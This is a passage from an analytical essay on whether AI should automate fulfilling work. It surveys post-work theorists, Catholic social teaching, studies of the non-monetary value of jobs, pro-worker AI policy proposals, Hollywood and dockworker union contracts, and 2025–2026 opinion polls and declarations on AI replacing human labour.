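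This argument is persuasive about the people who would live through the change, and Scripter limits his claim to them. He mentions the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who thinks generations who had never known work might have nothing to grieve for. The argument is a good reason to automate slowly, an idea Scripter likes, but it does not show that a settled society without jobs would be bad.

### The post-work left and its critics

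Some people on the left want full automation as much as the founders of Mechanize do, but they want the public to own the machines. They hold the post-work view that paid employment should stop being the centre of life and the main source of income. *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, called for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic. Aaron Bastani argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that solar power, automation and biotechnology could make necessities almost free if private owners did not keep them artificially scarce.

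Aaron Benanav shares much of their ideal but rejects their account of what has gone wrong. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he pointed out that output per worker had been growing slowly, when it should have been growing quickly if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. He blamed poor job prospects on decades of weak economic growth, as more countries competed to sell manufactured goods in crowded world markets. Most people who lost out ended up in insecure, badly paid work, since few could afford to stay unemployed. Benanav thought people could free themselves from most drudgery by sharing out the necessary work, without waiting for machines to do everything. His diagnosis covers the decades before generative AI, so it offers little evidence about what much more capable machines will do to jobs.

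In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, the Leeds economist David Spencer objects to the idea that work is meaningless. He thinks post-work writers rely too much on the anthropologist David Graeber's notion of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider pointless. Many workers find their jobs rewarding, and pointless tasks usually make up only part of a job. How good a job is depends largely on how much control and variety it gives the worker, and employers can change both.

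Spencer is just as critical of economists who praise work. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want to steer technology towards good jobs, but he thinks they overlook using it to shorten the working week. Like Karl Marx and the designer William Morris, Spencer wants work to be both shorter and better, and he thinks this would require workers to control the technology. His answer is attractive while production still requires people. Once it did not, machines could do even well-designed jobs, and the problem in Gans's model would return.

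### Work in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has long taught that the worker matters more than the product. In the encyclical *Laborem exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished work in the objective sense (what people make and the technology they use) from work in the subjective sense (the activity of a person). He argued that the value of work comes mainly from the person doing it, so a street sweeper's work has the same basic dignity as a scientist's. He wrote that "work is 'for man' and not man 'for work'". In his view, people who work share in God's activity as creator, provide for their families, serve the common good and become more fully human.

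John Paul II called technology an ally, but warned that it could become almost an enemy when it supplants workers and takes away their satisfaction and responsibility. On his view, a machine that makes a better chair does not replace what matters most about carpentry. The assumption in Gans's model is nearly the opposite. But service to others is also part of the teaching, and that may be harder when nobody needs the chair. John Paul II also counted study, running a home and raising children as work, so a person without a job could still do much of what he meant by the word.

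*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warns that AI can deskill workers and put them under automated surveillance. It also repeats Pope Francis's view that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work, because this would harm humanity. On this view, AI should not automate all jobs, and the objection applies to dull jobs as well as fulfilling ones.

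Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote the encyclical *Rerum novarum* on the condition of workers during the Industrial Revolution. He compared that period with the arrival of AI. On 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, he signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence".

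### Work compared with money

The best evidence that a job can be worth more than its wages comes from an experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues describe in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They assigned 745 people to paid work, weekly cash of equal value, or a control group. The work improved psychological well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

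Both groups received the same amount of money, so money cannot explain the difference. But refugees in the camps are poor, cannot leave freely and have few ways to fill the day. A choir or a course might have helped them as much as a job, though the experiment did not test this. The result shows that having something to do can matter a great deal to people with very little. It does not show whether that has to be a job, or whether rich people with plenty of choices would feel the same.

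Jacobs asked people in richer and freer conditions, though only about a hypothetical choice. In his model, the income that would persuade someone to leave a job equals their salary, plus the money value of anything else they would lose, minus the value of what they would gain. Anyone willing to leave for less than their salary must therefore expect the other gains to outweigh the other losses. Most people would leave for their full salary, and many for less. Half of those who worked mainly for pay would accept 70% of their salary or less, and half of those who worked for purpose would accept 80% or less.

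A fifth of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. The share was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%). Without the job, 79% of those who worked mainly for pay would choose leisure or travel, while 57% of those who worked for purpose would volunteer or look after someone.

Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey and is one of Jacobs's employers. The Indian sample was unusually urban and well educated. A more basic problem is that people imagined leaving their own job while everyone else kept working. They could still expect charities to need volunteers, and perhaps friends to envy them. Their answers suggest that most people could do without their present job for the right price, but not that they would enjoy a society where nobody had a job.

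### Which meaningful tasks AI can do

People often hope that machines will take the drudgery and leave the interesting parts. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, 2026) tested this by asking 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well on questions such as whether the task made them happy or seemed pointless. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to produce similar ratings for 10,131 tasks, and a patent-based index to identify which tasks AI was likely to be able to do or speed up.

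The more exposed tasks scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationship building. The researchers counted differences as small as a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, so the average gaps may be slight. When they used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences held up, but the one for creativity did not.

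*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares survey scores for satisfaction and meaning in 417 occupations with two estimates of exposure to automation. With the 2013 estimates, the jobs most at risk tended to be the less satisfying ones. With the 2023 estimates, which account for large language models, this pattern weakened or even reversed. This may be partly because the 2013 estimates measure the chance that computers could take over a job, while the 2023 estimates measure how much of its work language models could speed up. High exposure in the 2023 estimates therefore doesn't mean that a job will disappear. Language models might even improve the job, for example by halving the time a teacher spends planning lessons.

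The two studies also seem to disagree about that teacher. O'Neill and colleagues list teachers and therapists among the satisfying occupations that AI now threatens, while Ranjit and colleagues found that teaching and counselling contain many of the tasks least exposed to it. Both could be right, since a therapist's note-writing may be more exposed than talking to patients. Such studies can suggest which parts of a job will change first, but under full automation machines could do all of them. Neither study examined how people would live after that.

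## Can the fulfilling jobs be kept, and who would decide?

Some economists think people can still choose how AI changes work. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson imagined that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had built machines to do every job in the ancient world. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no antibiotics or aircraft, because most progress since then has come from doing new things. Brynjolfsson also warned that machines that imitate people make workers easy to replace. The trap in his title is that workers then lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a share of the gains. He preferred augmentation, which keeps workers necessary, and complained that governments encourage automation instead by taxing capital income more lightly than wages.

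### Five kinds of technology

Augmentation does not always raise pay. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) divides new technology into five kinds. A labour-augmenting tool, such as an electric cable stripper, makes an electrician faster at something she already does. A capital-augmenting improvement gives her a better cable stripper. Automation would be a robot that installs the cable without her. Expertise-levelling technology lets less trained people do an expert's task, as when the pulse oximeter allowed medical technicians to check a patient's blood oxygen without a laboratory. Task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before, as fibre-optic networks did for electricians, who had to learn to plan and maintain them.

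The three economists think only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Better tools can lower a worker's pay. Suppose an electrician fits ten cables an hour at $5 each and earns $50. With a better tool she fits twenty, but if her competitors buy the same tool and the price falls to $2, she earns $40. Levelling helps the technician but may hurt the expert, and automation makes old expertise less valuable. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike partly over AI, which could make their storytelling skill less valuable. New tasks require expertise that few people have yet, so they raise the value of human work without taking business from anyone already doing it.

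Few technologies meet this standard. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps aircraft mechanics diagnose difficult faults. It would make mechanics more capable, but it would also let novices compete with veterans. Their clearest example of a technology that meets the standard is a hypothetical program that trains mechanics to repair spacecraft, which harms nobody only because hardly anyone does that job yet. In *WTF is Pro-Worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans complained that he still did not know what the term meant after reading their paper.

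It can also depend on the employer. One of the paper's real examples is an assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app, probably built on similar technology, to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The three economists admit they cannot predict which approach will prevail, or whether employers will use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

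They think companies invest too little in tools that help workers, though they concede that their evidence is anecdotal. One reason they give is that workers who are hard to replace can claim a share of the profits, so managers may buy automation that lowers total output if it leaves shareholders with more. They also blame the AI field's devotion to building machines that exceed all human abilities.

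They propose nine policies, none of which would stop a company from automating a job that people love. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of US health care, and federal, state and local governments cover 92% of spending on schools, so governments could ask for AI that helps nurses and teachers. Governments would need their own AI experts to do this well, and the federal government could also fund research through grants and prizes. Congress could tax hiring a worker and buying software equally. The remaining proposals are stricter antitrust enforcement, more say for workers, legal protection for the expertise that AI companies use as training data, and looser licensing rules. Looser rules could let a nurse practitioner with AI do some of a doctor's work, though doctors might object.

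### Can anyone steer it?

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that society cannot dictate a technology's economic value before it exists. This is a serious problem for detailed plans, but governments have encouraged new kinds of work without knowing what they would be. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 study by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who used census records to find people in newly created occupations. During the Second World War, the US government commissioned large factories. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with these factories than in similar counties, though there had been no difference in 1940. The effect was small, but officials achieved it just by ordering goods.

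The same study found that 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. New work went disproportionately to people under 30 and to graduates, so it may be little help to a 55-year-old who has lost their job. New work also paid more than comparable existing work, but the advantage shrank as more people learned the skills.

Even an endless supply of new tasks might not create new jobs if AI can learn them too. In the past, people usually kept a new task for years because engineers needed time to build a machine for it. If an AI system could learn the task as quickly as a person, and its developer could then run a million copies, the skill might never be scarce enough to pay well.

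Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such AI is a distant prospect and that it would be foolish to plan as if it were certain. They argue that a machine working alone has to be nearly flawless, whereas an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes. But the assistant's advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. Their policies make sense as a way to create more good jobs while AI still needs people, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not show how to keep jobs once AI can do the work alone.

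In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it. They point out that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish had independently developed many of the same technologies and institutions before they met. They think AI that only helps workers could not last, because AI that replaces workers would outcompete it.

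Their history is better evidence that technologies get invented than that they get used. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades, even though scientists know how they might attempt it. But few businesses lose money because of that ban, whereas a company that kept its staff after its rivals automated could go bankrupt. The inevitability argument is therefore strongest for goods that compete on price across borders. It is weaker for schools and courts, where voters can decide to pay for a human and the work can't easily move abroad. Mechanize sells tools for automating work, so it benefits if people believe that resistance is pointless.

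### What unions have won

Two Hollywood unions, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023, partly to set limits on AI.

The writers' settlement established that AI cannot count as a writer. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, explains that a studio can't give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers, and cannot make them use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees. A studio can still generate a script, but it loses much of the saving if it then needs a guild member to fix it.

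The actors mainly won control over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse the scans for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. Under the 2023 deal, a studio needed an actor's "clear and conspicuous" consent to make a replica that would stand in for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). It also had to pay for the days the actor would have worked in person. The consent rule had exceptions, including for changes that kept to the original script and performance.

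Synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying a particular actor, were harder to restrict. The 2023 contract required studios to notify the union and bargain before using one in a human role. Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* notes that these terms did not cover non-human characters, and that the union could claim only money if a studio broke them.

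Both unions signed four-year contracts in 2026. The writers kept their earlier protections and gained a right to written notice if a studio licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the WGA's summary doesn't list a right to refuse or a guaranteed fee. Just over 90% of the writers who voted approved the contract.

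The actors got more, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the new terms. Studios cannot use replicas to replace striking actors where the actors' consent is required and they could refuse to work. From July 2027, new productions will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. If an actor supplies their own replica, the studio must pay at least the daily minimum for using it. Replicas made from ordinary footage now get the same protection as those made from scans.

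The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" over those of synthetic performers. They said they did not intend to cast a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the contract does not define that phrase. The union had been expected to ask for a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, which would have required producers to pay a human actor's earnings into a fund. Studio sources called that a nonstarter. Instead, the union can take disputed cases to arbitration and seek damages greater than an actor's pay. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the month or so of bargaining and the uncertain outcome to deter producers from using synthetic performers.

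So the contracts forbid some abuses, such as copying an actor during a strike, but they mostly make replacement slower and more expensive. A studio with a good enough reason can still use a synthetic performer. Consent also protects the person scanned better than it protects everyone else. If a famous actor licensed a replica for ten films a year, lesser-known actors would lose parts they might have had. The contracts do not cover people who make videos or films outside the union system, and they do not provide work for people who have yet to get a first job.

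Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have gone further. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024. Its contract, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated equipment and allows partly automated machinery only with protections for jobs. The union could win these terms because a port cannot move overseas and a strike there quickly disrupts trade. Its success had little to do with whether unloading containers is fulfilling. Poets may love their work more than crane operators do, but they don't have this bargaining power.

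### Art without an income

In March 2024, the fantasy author Joanna Maciejewska complained online that AI was heading in the wrong direction. She wrote, "I want AI to do my laundry and dishes," so that she could make art and write, instead of the other way round. She later explained that she wanted AI to take over tasks people hate, such as doing taxes, rather than tasks they love, and that she had not been asking for a laundry robot.

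Her remark became popular because it describes work that many people would do for nothing. But taken literally, it is a complaint about which tasks AI does first. If machines eventually did the dishes too, she could write all day. Nobody would have to stop writing because machines could also write, just as amateur choirs still sing even though professional recordings are better and nearly free.

But losing the income would make it harder to use that freedom. In a survey by Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge, published in November 2025, 51% of 258 British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. About 39% said it had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to in future. The survey did not use a random sample, so worried novelists may have been more likely to answer. Still, many writers have little income to lose. A 2022 survey put the median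 earnings of professional authors in Britain at about £7,000 a year.

Even a modest advance can buy a novelist a few months away from another job, and the prospect of a career persuades people to spend years learning to write. People already write without proper pay and might go on doing so, but if novelists lost their advances to AI before there was a generous basic income, more novels would come from people with savings or rich spouses. With a secure income for everyone, Maciejewska would have more time to write than most novelists have now. But many writers want readers as much as they want time, and she might still find it hard to get them if machines produced a million good novels a day.

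Artists also object that companies trained AI on their work without permission or payment. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with the music piracy of the Napster era, when technology changed faster than the law and musicians bore the cost. The objection is a strong argument for compensation, but a company that paid for every book could still put novelists out of work.

### What people tell pollsters

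In a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, more people preferred guaranteed jobs than a guaranteed income when asked to suppose that AI handled most tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, two non-profits interested in sharing the wealth from AI, ran the survey and released the results in April 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and 39% a "Guaranteed Income Society". Perrigo (2026) reports in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* that the other 9% had no preference.

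The choice was not quite even, because the description of the jobs society included shorter hours and better conditions, which many people might also choose over their own working life. The researchers recruited people online, two-thirds of them under 35, and do not claim that the sample represents any country. In North America the gap was smaller, at 47% to 41%.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked 12,000 Americans about a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, apparently late 2025). Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the chance to pursue their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% did. Most respondents thought jobs give people dignity and purpose, and more wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to pay a basic income. A plurality wanted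 every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found even more support for work in April 2026. It asked over 2,000 adults whether people without disabilities should have "to work, or be actively seeking work, to be eligible for welfare benefits", and 75% said yes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Americans Still Believe in Work. The AI Crowd Hasn’t Gotten the Memo* (2026). But the question was about welfare today, when most people who look for a job can eventually find one. Someone could support the rule now and oppose it if machines had taken all the jobs.

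The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Its *New Poll* (2026) summarises the result as 80% to 10% in favour of keeping humans in charge. Respondents chose between two packages. In one, AI serves people without replacing them, society protects children and privacy, and companies answer for the harm they do. In the other, AI moves fast, developers avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works. A voter who wanted machines to do every job but also wanted to protect children would probably have chosen the first. The result shows that few likely voters want AI with hardly any regulation, but not how many would refuse full automation if it came with strict rules and a good income, because the poll didn't offer that option.

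People hold these preferences even though many dislike their jobs. In the global survey, only 27% said their job met their own definition of a good one, though 67% thought it made a meaningful contribution to the world. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people are defending what jobs ought to provide, rather than the jobs they have. Financially insecure people also preferred guaranteed jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

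Trust probably matters as well. In the same survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right, and a guaranteed income would usually depend on the government. Workers can leave a bad employer more easily than people living on a state payment can leave their state. People can also want to leave their own job without wanting jobs to disappear. Most people in the survey by Jacobs would leave their job if they still received their full salary, but they were imagining a world where everyone else still worked.

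### The "race to replace"

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked whether to automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. It published a new answer in March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which supporters had finished at a meeting in New Orleans in January. The declaration describes a "race to replace" in which AI takes over several fulfilling jobs first, replacing "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and then most jobs and decision-making roles. Its objection is that replacing people would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines".

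The coalition was unusually broad. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Acemoglu and Autor also endorsed it. Such different people could agree partly because signing meant accepting only "the spirit" of the coalition's 33 principles. A union leader who mainly wants to protect wages and a pastor who cares more about families could both sign.

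None of the principles reserves a particular job for people. The closest they come to preventing full automation is a proposed ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. If both conditions were met, the ban would end, however many jobs were at stake. Under another principle, decisions about AI's role in transforming work "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". This develops the letter's old complaint about unelected tech leaders, but the drafters do not explain how the public would give or withhold its support. The procedure matters because a national vote could allow machines to replace actors even if every actor opposed it, while a union contract could keep actors in work without the wider public being consulted.
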